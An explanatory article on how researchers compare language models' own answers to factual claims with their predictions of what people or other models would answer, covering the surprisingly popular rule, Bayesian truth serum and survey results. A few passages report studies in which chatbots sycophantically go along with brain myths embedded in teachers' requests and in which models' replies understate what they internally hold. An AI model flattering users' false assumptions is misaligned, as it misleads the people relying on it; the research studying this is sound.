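# Language models' own answers to factual claims and their predictions of what others would answer

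## Asking a model what it believes and what others would answer

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text; the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Researchers can ask a model whether a factual claim is true, and how other people or other models would answer the same question. The two answers can differ, and researchers study whether the difference helps identify the correct answer.

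It is a myth that some people are "left-brained" and others "right-brained", and that this helps explain differences in how they learn. The myth grew partly out of findings that some skills, such as language, depend more on one side of the brain. In *Dispelling the Myth* (2017), Macdonald, Germine and colleagues found that 64% of the general public in an American online survey marked the claim as true, as did 49% of educators and 32% of people who had taken many university courses on the brain.

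Suppose a model gets both questions, answers that the claim is false, and estimates that 60% of American adults would call it true. "False" is the model's own answer. The 60% is its predicted peer answer, and American adults are the peer group, the population the prediction is about. The belief gap is the difference between the model's own answer and its predicted peer answer. If "false" counts as 0% and "true" as 100%, the gap here is 60 points. The prediction's target is the actual vote share, the fraction of the peer group that gives that answer, which here is "true".

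The subtraction needs some care because it compares different kinds of quantity, a degree of confidence and a share of people. A model may put a 60% chance on the claim about brains being true, or it may expect 60% of people to accept the claim.

### Four ways to read an answer

The simplest method is to take one reply at face value. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, did this with 50 myths, the left-brain claim among them. They told each model to begin with "True" or "False" and counted every "True" as a belief. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths and GPT-4o 24%, against 51% and 63% in the human results that served as a comparison. (Models do not always come out ahead of people. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), they erred on 44.8% of 28 items about autism, and people on 36.2%.)

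The second method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. A model usually draws each next piece of text at random from weighted options, so it can answer "True" now and "False" a minute later, and a single reply doesn't show how close the decision was. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (2025), put each of 20 brain myths to three chatbots 14 times, always in a new chat. The chatbots misjudged the myths in 26% to 27% of the replies that gave a verdict.

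A researcher who can see the probability a model gives each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) does not need to sample its answer repeatedly. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that begin a "Yes" (capitalised or not, with or without a leading space), does the same for "No", and takes the logarithm of the ratio. It also runs every question under two instructions, one offering "Yes or No" and one "No or Yes", and averages the results, which tends to cancel out any bias towards the word that comes first.

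The fourth method is to ask the model to state its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt shows the model a question with its own earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The number measures confidence in the answer rather than in the claim, so a model that answers "false" and chooses "Almost certain" gives the claim at most a 10% chance of being true.

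The invented figures below show how much these readings can differ for one model and one claim when the model's predicted peer answer is 60% "true".

| Reading | Result | Weight on "true" | Belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | "False" | 0% | 60 points |
| 20 repeated replies | 6 "true", 12 "false", 2 unclear | 33% of clear replies | 27 points |
| Token probabilities | 0.27 "true", 0.63 "false", 0.10 other | 30% after dropping "other" | 30 points |
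| Stated confidence | "Almost certain" that "false" is right | 0 to 10% | 50 to 60 points |

Every row favours "false", but the gap is more than twice as large in the first row as in the second. If the model answers immediately, the second and third rows agree apart from sampling variation. If it reasons first, its verdict depends on the reasoning, and the probabilities at the start of the reply no longer determine it. The model generates its stated confidence as separate text, which need not match either figure. A belief gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher measured the model's own answer.

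The wording of a prompt also affects the answers. Richter and colleagues turned the myths into requests that a teacher might type, such as asking for strategies to suit students' dominant brain hemispheres. The chatbots then failed to correct the misconception in 51% to 66% of cases. Adding a sentence that asked them to correct unsupported assumptions reduced the errors to between 14% and 24%. Koopman and Zuccon found a milder effect. Opening the prompt with "I truly believe" produced the most agreement with the myths, and professing scepticism generally produced the least.

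### Who the others are

A prediction of what others would answer can be a choice ("most would say true") or a percentage, and the wording of the question can also affect the result. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares questions about a model's own behaviour with questions about a typical AI assistant. One pair concerned giving up an answer when the user suggests a different one. On the items where the replies diverged most, the model answered the "would you" question with a policy, "I would not", and so gave an estimate of exactly zero cases. When asked in how many of 100 such situations a typical assistant would give way, the same model reasoned about how companies train assistants, and in one case answered 100. The experiment is about conduct rather than facts, but some of the gap between a model's own factual answers and its predictions of others' answers may likewise arise because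 the model treats one question as a request for a position and the other as a request for a statistic.

Other researchers instead ask whether a model will be correct, as in a yes-or-no prompt about a named model in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025). This differs from asking which answer the other model will give, because the predictor must use its own view of the correct answer to get from one to the other. If it believes the left-brain claim is true and expects the other model to be right, it has in effect predicted that the other model will answer "true".

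The accuracy of a prediction also depends on which population the model is asked about. In the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, a prediction of 60% for the left-brain claim would be close for the general public, 11 points too high for educators and 28 points too high for people with many neuroscience courses. The groups ranked in the same order on the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, but the gaps between them were different, with 36% of the public, 33% of educators and 14% of people with many neuroscience courses accepting it. The survey's "general public" were volunteers on a science website, all with at least some college education, so the survey did not measure what American adults in general would answer.

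Models do respond differently depending on whether the others are described as humans or AI models. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick 33. One who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. In 21 of the models, the median guess was 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against "AI models like you". A guess of 20 fits an expected average of 30. The remaining seven models drew no clear distinction or showed odd patterns; GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 every time. Kim interprets the differences as self-awareness, but most of the result can be explained more modestly if the models associate humans with weaker play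 than AI systems. The right guess also depends entirely on what the other players do, so the game cannot show whether any model is better informed about facts.

When the peers are copies of the model itself, their actual vote share is the frequency of each answer over repeated replies, which is also one way to measure the model's own answer. Under that measure, a model that predicted its copies perfectly would show no belief gap, whether its usual answer was right or wrong. A gap can be informative when the peers are other models or people, because they can hold answers that the predictor does not.

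We check a model's answer against the evidence about brains and its prediction against a count of respondents, so it can get one right and the other wrong. It can call the left-brain claim true and still predict the public's 64% exactly, or call it false and predict that hardly anyone believes it. A large gap also doesn't show that the model is better informed than the public. Macdonald and colleagues also asked whether people use their brains 24 hours a day, which they do, and only 6% of the public got it wrong. A model that answered "false" and correctly predicted that 94% would answer "true" would be wrong despite having a belief gap of 94 points.

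### What "belief" can mean for a model

Operationally, a model's belief about a claim is its own answer, as measured by a stated method. Researchers call this answer a first-order belief, and they call the model's prediction of its peers' answer a meta-belief. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model should be called a belief.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives reasons not to take models' self-reports on trust. A model asked what it believes need not draw on any internal record, because a fluent imitation of a well-informed person could suit its training just as well. Everything in the prompt can shape the reply, so no wording of the question gives direct access to what the model "really" thinks. For example, a model told to pretend that the left-brain claim is true may answer "true", just as a model that believed the claim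 would. One can check people's words against their actions, such as where they put their money, but the models Levinstein and Herrmann had in mind produced only text.

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by training a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements labeled true or false. On scientific facts that the probes had not seen, the one reading the model's last layer was right 83% of the time. On negated versions of such facts ("the earth doesn't orbit the sun"), it was right 41% of the time, which is below chance, and further training that included other negated statements raised this only to 53%. The probe had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in its training examples but not in negated statements.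 Levinstein and Herrmann still rejected the arguments that models lack beliefs, and called the question largely empirical.

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues used probes more narrowly. They took about 1,700 questions with short answers, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models. They paired each correct answer with each incorrect answer to the same question, and measured knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The score was either the probability of generating the answer, the probability of the token "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, or the output of a probe.

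Their worked example is the question of who produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B generated "BMW" with a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" with a probability of 0.01. When prompted to judge the candidate answers, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses", which is correct, and "BMW Group", which is not. The probe ranked the two correct answers highest. Of eight pairs of answers, the generation probability ranked three correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

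Across the three models, the probe's average ranking score beat the best outward score by 40% in relative terms. The gain ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, and a smaller run with the larger Qwen3-32B gave 12.5%. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions, so the probe could not have memorised them. However, the probe was not tested on negation, and it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The result shows that a model's reply can understate the information it holds. A model's own answer of "false" is then a poor record of what it could have contributed, and the same may well be true of its prediction about others.

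Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, left the inside of the model alone and tested for coherence. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the culprit in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. One question asked for a numerical probability, two for graded judgements, and thirteen for decisions, some of them bets. If the model acts as though it has a belief, one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, the assumed relation is

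logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In words, the higher the belief, the likelier the "yes", while α and β allow each question its own threshold and sharpness. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance gives 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

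In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the responses together, which is their most useful finding for anyone who can only ask a model questions. Gekhman and colleagues had found that verbal scores performed poorly, but they tested small models on obscure facts, so the two results need not conflict. Weaker models' answers also changed with the framing. A 33% threshold for acting, a missed case that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2:1 odds all call for the same decision, yet these models often required more certainty when the decision was a bet. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

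Coherence is limited evidence of what a model believes, for two reasons. First, when Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the resulting probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to take, so part of a "belief" belongs to one conversation and not to the model as a whole. Second, a model that played a role consistently would pass a coherence test as well as one expressing a sincere view, so Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a good tool for predicting behaviour.

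### Questions without an answer key

This matters in practice because many questions have no answer key. Repeating the question does not solve the problem. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and taking the most common of 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%. A perfect judge choosing among the same samples would have reached 44.3%, so the samples often included a correct answer that was not the most common one. The probe reached 23.7%, but it had to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which are not available without a key.

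A majority vote needs no answer key, but it gives the wrong answer whenever most voters share a mistake, as the 64% do about left-brained people. Voters can also predict what others will answer, which doesn't require a key either. The surprisingly popular rule, for instance, picks the answer whose actual vote share most exceeds its predicted share. This can be an answer that most voters reject.

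## The theory of recovering truth from predictions about others

The surprisingly popular rule grew out of a scheme for paying people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. To illustrate both, suppose a panel votes on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and each member also predicts how many of the others will say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and better known. Eighty percent of the panel vote yes, and these members predict 95% yes votes on average. The other 20% know that Harrisburg is the capital, vote no, and expect 80% of the panel to make the mistake.

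A majority vote gives the wrong answer here, because 80% of the panel voted yes. The panel's average prediction was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% yes, so "yes" has a surprise gap of −12 points. The panel predicted 8% for "no" and 20% voted for it, a gap of +12 points, so the surprisingly popular rule picks "no".

### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, an economist at MIT, proposed the payment scheme in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. He designed it for questions on which a researcher can't verify anyone's answer, such as whether a scientist has ever left out inconvenient data. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts the vote share of every possible answer. A respondent who gives answer *k* then receives the score

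log(*v*ₖ / *m*ₖ) + α · Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · log(*p*ⱼ / *v*ⱼ).

Here *v*ⱼ is the actual vote share of answer *j*, *p*ⱼ is the share this respondent predicted for it, and *m*ⱼ is the geometric mean of the panel's predictions for it, which is the exponential of their average logarithm.

The first term, the information score, is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than the panel predicted and negative if it is less common. The second term, the prediction score, is zero if the respondent predicted every share exactly and falls below zero as the prediction gets worse, with errors about common answers counting most. The positive constant α sets the weight of the prediction score relative to the information score. With α = 1, the panel's scores add up to zero, so the scheme only moves money between respondents.

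In the Philadelphia example, the geometric mean of the predictions is 91.8% for yes and 6.6% for no. With natural logarithms, a yes voter gets an information score of log(0.80 / 0.918) = −0.14 and a prediction score of −0.14. A no voter gets an information score of log(0.20 / 0.066) = 1.11 and a prediction score of 0, because they predicted the split exactly.

Prelec showed that respondents trying to give a surprisingly common answer should give their honest one. Holding an opinion gives someone a reason to think it fairly common. People who don't hold it lack that reason, so they will tend to predict less support for it. From the respondent's point of view, the panel is therefore likely to underestimate how common their answer is. The argument requires a large panel whose other members are also honest, so honesty is an equilibrium but may not be the best policy if others are dishonest.

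Researchers have since proposed many other mechanisms for the same purpose. Lehmann (2024) reviewed them and suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. The surprisingly popular rule is a simple one. It omits the payments and chooses an answer by comparing actual and predicted votes.

### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Giving more weight to panel members who say they are confident can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly, as *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows. The paper compares the question about Philadelphia with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In the paper's model, the two questions produce identical votes and confidence.

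| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes voters | 67% of the panel, 67% sure | 67% of the panel, 67% sure |
| No voters | 33% of the panel, 83% sure | 33% of the panel, 83% sure |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

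The two cases differ in how the panel would have voted if the truth had been otherwise. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would have voted yes, so 67% is a poor result for "yes". If Columbia were not the capital, only 17% would have voted yes, so 67% is a good result. Votes and confidence don't contain this information, but predictions of others' votes do. Prelec and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of votes and confidence, any answer could be correct under some possible state of background knowledge.

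### Deriving the rule for two answers

Suppose a panel votes on a question with two possible answers, A and B. If A is true, 30% of the panel will vote A, and if B is true, 10% will. Every member knows these percentages and initially gives A a 40% chance of being true. Each member then receives some private evidence and votes for the answer that now seems more likely.

A member whose evidence favours A uses Bayes' rule to update the 40%:

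0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.18 = 67%.

This member sees a 67% chance that A gets 30% of the votes and a 33% chance that it gets 10%, so the member's prediction is 0.67 × 30% + 0.33 × 10% = 23.3%. For a member who votes B, the chance that A is true falls to 0.28 / 0.82 = 34%, and the same calculation gives a prediction of 16.8%. The panel's average prediction depends on how many members vote each way.

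| | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Actual vote for A | 30% | 10% |
| Average prediction for A | 0.3 × 23.3% + 0.7 × 16.8% = 18.8% | 0.1 × 23.3% + 0.9 × 16.8% = 17.5% |
| Surprise gap of A | +11.2 points | −7.5 points |
| Majority vote | B (wrong) | B (right) |
| Surprisingly popular rule | A (right) | B (right) |

Most of the panel votes B in both worlds, so the majority vote doesn't show which world is the real one. The surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer in both.

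The rule works because every prediction mixes the two worlds. Write *a* for A's vote share if A is true and *b* for its share if B is true, with *a* greater than *b*. A member who gives A a probability of *q* predicts

*q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · *b*,

which lies between *b* and *a* unless the member is certain. The average of such predictions lies between them too. If A is true, its actual share is *a*, the upper end of the range, and A beats the average prediction. If B is true, A's share is *b*, and A falls short. The argument doesn't require A or B to have a majority in either world.

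The method does require that A gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. In the proof by Prelec and colleagues, this follows because members vote for A only if their belief in A is above some threshold, and for B if it is below. A vote for A is therefore evidence for A, so such votes must be more frequent when A is true.

The size of the surprise gap is easy to misread because the gap can be small for either a hopeless question or an easy one. If A is true, its gap is (1 − *q̄*) · (*a* − *b*), where *q̄* is the panel's average belief in A. The gap therefore shrinks if the votes hardly depend on the truth or if nearly everyone is already convinced of the right answer.

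A single respondent's belief gap, the difference between their own answer and the answer they predict from peers, is even less informative. A member who votes A predicts 23.3% for A in both worlds, so their gap is the same whether A is true or false. The two worlds differ only in how many members give each combination of vote and prediction. The rule therefore has to compare the panel's predictions with its actual votes, and one respondent can't supply both.

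The example also shows that an answer's supporters predict more votes for it than its opponents do, here 23.3% against 16.8%. People did the same in Prelec and colleagues' experiments on state capitals, where respondents who marked a statement as true predicted that 73% would agree, while those who marked it as false predicted that 49% would call it true. Among dermatologists judging skin lesions, those who chose "malignant" predicted that 79% would choose it, while those who chose "benign" predicted 34%. Some of this gap may come from people projecting their own views onto others, but ideal reasoners would also show a gap, because their own view is evidence about what others have seen.

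### More than two answers

With three or more options, several can get more votes than predicted, and the one with the largest surprise gap need not be correct. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different score for such questions, the prediction-normalised vote:

*V*(*k*) = *v*ₖ · Σᵢ *g*(*i* | *k*) / *g*(*k* | *i*),

where *g*(*i* | *k*) is the vote share that supporters of *k* predict, on average, for answer *i*. An answer scores well if its supporters expect many votes for its rivals while the rivals' supporters expect few votes for it. In the example above, if A is true, A scores 1.67 and B scores 0.85. These scores are in the same ratio as the probabilities that the two groups give to A, 67% and 34%. That holds in general: the score finds the voters who would be least surprised to learn the truth, without anyone having to know what the truth is.

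The correct answer has the highest score if the people who vote for each answer give it more probability than other voters do. This condition can fail. Suppose one group gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% and votes for the first, while a second group gives them 45%, 55% and 0% and votes for the second. If the first answer is true, the score would favour the second group's answer, because that group gave the true answer more probability.

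### What happens when the conditions fail

The proofs assume that panel members share the same background knowledge, draw independent evidence, report honestly, and predict others' answers competently, and that some members have evidence that bears on the truth. No researcher will ever have a panel that meets all of these conditions.

Shared background knowledge includes how many people would vote each way in each world. Suppose 6% of a panel believe that the Moon landings were staged and expect 15% to agree with them, while the other 94% expect only 3% to say so. The average prediction is 3.7%, and because the actual vote of 6% is higher, the rule concludes that the landings were staged. The majority has underestimated how many people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. If the majority had predicted 6%, the average would have been 6.5% and the rule would have been right. Prelec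 conceded in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* (2017) that minorities can be badly wrong, but argued that better-informed people often also know that others lack their information. The rule cannot distinguish such people from a fringe group that also knows it is outnumbered.

Independence means that, once you know the truth, learning one member's evidence doesn't help you predict another's. If half of the people who would have voted A read the same misleading article and vote B instead, A's share drops from 30% to 15% even though A is true. Members who don't know about the article still predict a share of 23.3% or 16.8% for A, and the average prediction is 17.8%. A's actual share is below that average, so the rule picks B. A larger panel doesn't help if the new members have read the article too. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to violate this condition.

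Dishonest members can vote for an answer they don't believe, or make their preferred answer look surprisingly popular by predicting few votes for it. In the world where B is true, A's supporters make up 10% of the panel. If they all predicted 0% for A, the average prediction for A would fall only to 15.1% and the rule would still pick B. The same trick could change the result of a closer vote. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by the Bayesian truth serum, which gives an infinitely bad prediction score to anyone who predicts 0% for an answer that receives any votes.

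The rule doesn't need perfect predictions. If members consider only the world they think more likely, A voters predict 30% for A and B voters predict 10%. The average prediction is then 16% if A is true and 12% if B is true, and the rule still works. Guessing is more of a problem, because a respondent who has no idea and predicts 50% pulls the result towards the majority vote. If everyone does this, the rule always gives the same answer as the majority vote. In the example, the rule fails to pick A when A is true once more than about 36% of the panel guesses this way. Exaggerating how much people agree has the opposite effect, because it can make a mistaken minority look surprisingly large.

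The rule can also fail when the panel misjudges both worlds in the same direction. If the panel thinks that A would get 50% when true and 20% when false, its average prediction in the world where A is true is 31.8%. The actual 30% is below that prediction, so the rule rejects A, even though 30% is three times what A would have received if it were false.

Finally, the rule works only if some people have evidence that depends on the truth. Otherwise, *a* equals *b*, predictions match the votes, and chance decides which answer comes out ahead. If the available evidence is misleading, the rule at best finds the answer that the evidence supports. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this explicit by asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence".

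The proofs also assume an infinitely large panel. With only ten members, the rule picks A in the example if at least two vote for it, which makes it wrong 15% of the time if A is true and 26% if B is true. Prelec and colleagues simulated many such questions with randomly chosen priors and vote shares. Individual voters were right 75% of the time and majority votes 86%, while the rule was almost always right on large panels and good on small ones. These figures are for ideal reasoners, so they show what the method could achieve if people met its conditions.

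### Experiments on people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of questions. Every respondent answered the question and estimated how others would answer.

| Task | Respondents | Questions | Compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state capital? | Three panels: 51 MBA students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people at MIT | 50 per panel | 48% fewer errors |
| True-or-false trivia | 39 online workers | 80 | 14% fewer errors |
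| Is this skin lesion malignant? | 25 dermatologists in two groups | 80 images | Better, but not statistically significant |
| Is this artwork worth over $30,000? | Two panels: 20 MIT students, 20 art professionals | 90 per panel | Less bias against high prices |

Over all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which respondents also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the most confident supporters, but that difference was not statistically significant.

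The art experiment shows how the rule can help even when most individuals reason sensibly. Expensive works are rare, so someone who doesn't recognise a painting is reasonable to guess that it is cheap. A vote counts this shared assumption once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

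The choice of questions favoured the rule. The capitals task asked about each state's largest city, which in most states is not the capital, so the error was tempting. For the trivia task, the researchers used pilot surveys to select questions so that the majority was wrong about as often as it was right. The rule can only improve on a majority vote when the majority is wrong, so smaller gains are likely on an ordinary set of questions. In the trivia task, vague predictions also gave the rule little chance to overturn the majority. The average prediction lay between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% in the other experiments.

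The gains were smaller still when people had to forecast events. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies on American football (NFL), elections and basketball (NBA). They also analysed subgroups of experts, defined by scores on a knowledge quiz or by self-assessment.

| Panel | Events | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
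|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 216 NFL games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with high quiz scores | The same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers | 110 US elections | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Self-declared experts among them | The same elections | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Workers with high quiz scores | The same elections | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball and betting fans | 465 NBA games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

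Among people who had shown that they knew the subject, the rule did better than a majority vote, but only by two to seven events per study. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat both rules in all three studies. People who merely considered themselves experts did much worse with the rule than with a majority vote. This fits the theory, since overrating one's own knowledge gives no insight into what others know.

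In an earlier football study, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (2018), Lee, Danileiko and Vi initially reported that the rule outperformed every alternative they tried when applied to online workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Another researcher later alerted them to errors caused by a mistake in their code. Lee and colleagues then reported in a corrigendum that the rule predicted 170 of the season's 256 games correctly, not 174, slightly fewer than the majority vote of the same workers.

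In one game in the corrigendum, 22% of the workers picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the workers predicted on average that 20% would. That two-point gap was enough for the rule to overturn a large majority and choose the Browns, but the Steelers won. The rule applies however small the gap is, although a gap of this size could easily come from slightly poor predictions or from chance.

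More recent results on rankings are better. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2026), Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues asked 720 online workers to order four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by price. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and predicting a vote share for each would be tedious, so the workers predicted only others' most common ordering or first choice. The surprisingly popular method, applied to one pair of items at a time, recovered the true order better than conventional voting rules did.

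In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) compiled a larger dataset of 12,384 answers from 1,152 people and tried to reconstruct full rankings of 36 or 50 items from votes on groups of four or five. They measured success by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true order and around 0 for a random order. In one format with groups of five, respondents picked their top three and predicted the panel's whole ranking. Adding the predictions raised tau from 0.08 to 0.85 when the researchers combined the groups by counting wins between pairs of items, and from 0.41 to 0.92 under another voting rule. These gains are much larger than any found for forecasts. However, 720 of the participants, who worked with groups of four in the same three subject areas, were apparently the same people as in the earlier study, so the two results are probably not independent. Ranking countries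 by population is also a question of established fact on which some people are well informed, and according to the theory, predictions should help with such questions.

Predictions about others may be useful even when the surprisingly popular rule is not the best way to use them. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) asked for probabilities instead of votes, along with predictions of the probabilities others would give. Their own method of combining these reports significantly outperformed every other approach they tested on 500 two-option problems at five levels of difficulty.

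## Surveys comparing models' own views with their predictions about people

A language model's predictions about others can add something to its own answers only if the two sometimes differ. To see how often they do, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, collected answers on 4,407 statements from 35 models and 2,046 people. They asked respondents whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

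The statements come from news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two databases of everyday knowledge, and online participants who wrote them for the purpose. They range from "A ball is round" to "No one religion is the right path". Online workers classed 1,602 of them as facts and 2,805 as opinions. A fact here means a claim that someone could show to be right or wrong.

The human respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and almost all lived in the United States. Each rated 50 randomly chosen statements, so a statement received 23 ratings on average. The models rated all 4,407 statements. Nguyen and colleagues asked them the two questions in separate chats, so that one answer could not influence the other, and required each reply to begin with "yes" or "no". Where they could see the probabilities of these words, they took the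 more likely one as the model's answer. Otherwise they asked each question 23 to 50 times and took the more frequent answer.

Respondents had to decide for themselves whom "most other people" included. This may matter little for the human sample. According to *Commonsensicality*, an account of the human survey by CSSLab, the research group Watts founded, people's ideas of common sense varied little with race or political leaning. It is less clear which population a model's prediction describes.

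### Scoring the two answers

Many of the statements have no correct answer, so Nguyen and colleagues used the human majority as their yardstick. The majority answer is "agree" if at least half of a statement's human raters agreed with it, and "disagree" otherwise. A model's consensus score is the percentage of statements on which its own answer matches the majority answer. Its awareness score is the percentage on which its predicted peer answer does. The geometric mean of the two is the model's "commonsensicality":

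commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness).

GPT-5's own answers matched the majority on 71.9% of the statements and its predictions on 79.6%, which gives √(0.719 × 0.796), or about 76%.

One of the aphorisms is "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Twelve of the 21 people who rated it (57%) agreed, so the majority answer is "agree". A model can respond in four ways.

| Own answer | Would most people agree? | Consensus | Awareness |
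|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Yes | Match | Match |
| Agrees | No | Match | Miss |
| Disagrees | Yes | Miss | Match |
| Disagrees | No | Miss | Miss |

Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the aphorism but predicted that most people would agree, which puts it in the third row. If two of the 12 raters had disagreed instead, the majority answer would have been "disagree", and the model's same two replies would have counted as a match for consensus and a miss for awareness.

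The scores also depend on how willing a model is to answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would match the majority on every statement that most people accept, even if it knew nothing about people. Flan-T5-Small, the smallest model in the survey, scored 34.2%, which is worse than chance. A strong bias towards one answer is a likely cause.

### How often the answers differ

On average, the models gave different answers to the two questions for only about 10% of the statements. The average consensus score across the 35 models was 71.3%, so a typical model's own answer differed from the human majority's on almost 29% of the statements. If the model had predicted the majority perfectly, its two answers would have differed on exactly those statements. The models therefore gave different answers about a third as often as they would have with perfect predictions.

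When a model's own answer differs from its prediction, exactly one of the two matches the majority. The average awareness score is 72.8%, only 1.5 points above the average consensus score. Given a divergence rate of 10%, the prediction must have matched the majority in a little under 60% of these cases, compared with 50% by chance. One possible reason is that models project their own answers onto people, much as people do in the false consensus effect.

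OpenAI's models show a more encouraging pattern.

| Model | Released | Own answer matches majority | Prediction matches majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 78.3% | 75.4% | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | January 2024 | 77.6% | 79.2% | +1.6 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0% | 83.3% | +5.3 points |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5% | 77.9% | +5.4 points |
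| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 79.6% | +7.7 points |

The later models agreed with the public less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but they predicted the public's view better. GPT-5's predictions matched the public's view more often than its own answers did, by a margin that means the two must have differed on at least 7.7% of the statements. If they differed on 10%, the prediction was the one that matched the public's view in almost nine out of ten of those cases.

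These are five models from one company, and GPT-5 got an extra instruction not to explain its answers. Other results show that a model can distinguish between the two questions without being knowledgeable. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B had the largest difference, 9.3 points, but its predictions matched the majority on only 66.5% of the statements. GPT-5 is also the only model in the survey released after June 2024, so the survey provides little evidence about current systems.

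Nguyen and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for how often people's own views differ from their predictions about others, but two of their examples give a minimum for individual statements. Of the people who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed with it and all of them expected most others to agree, so at least 11% answered the two questions differently. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected most others to, so at least two gave different answers. The true rates could be higher, because people who differ in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Two examples also can't show whether people give different answers to the two questions more often than models do.

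### What the models disagree with people about

Models' own answers differed from their predictions about people mostly on statements that nobody could check. The statement on which the most models gave two different answers, 19 of 35, was "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way". Of the 25 statements with the most such models, 15 are aphorisms and several others are political, such as one supporting abortion rights and one about a path to citizenship for illegal immigrants. Only a few could be marked true or false, such as the claim that someone who leaves a fast food store with a bag will have a bag full of food.

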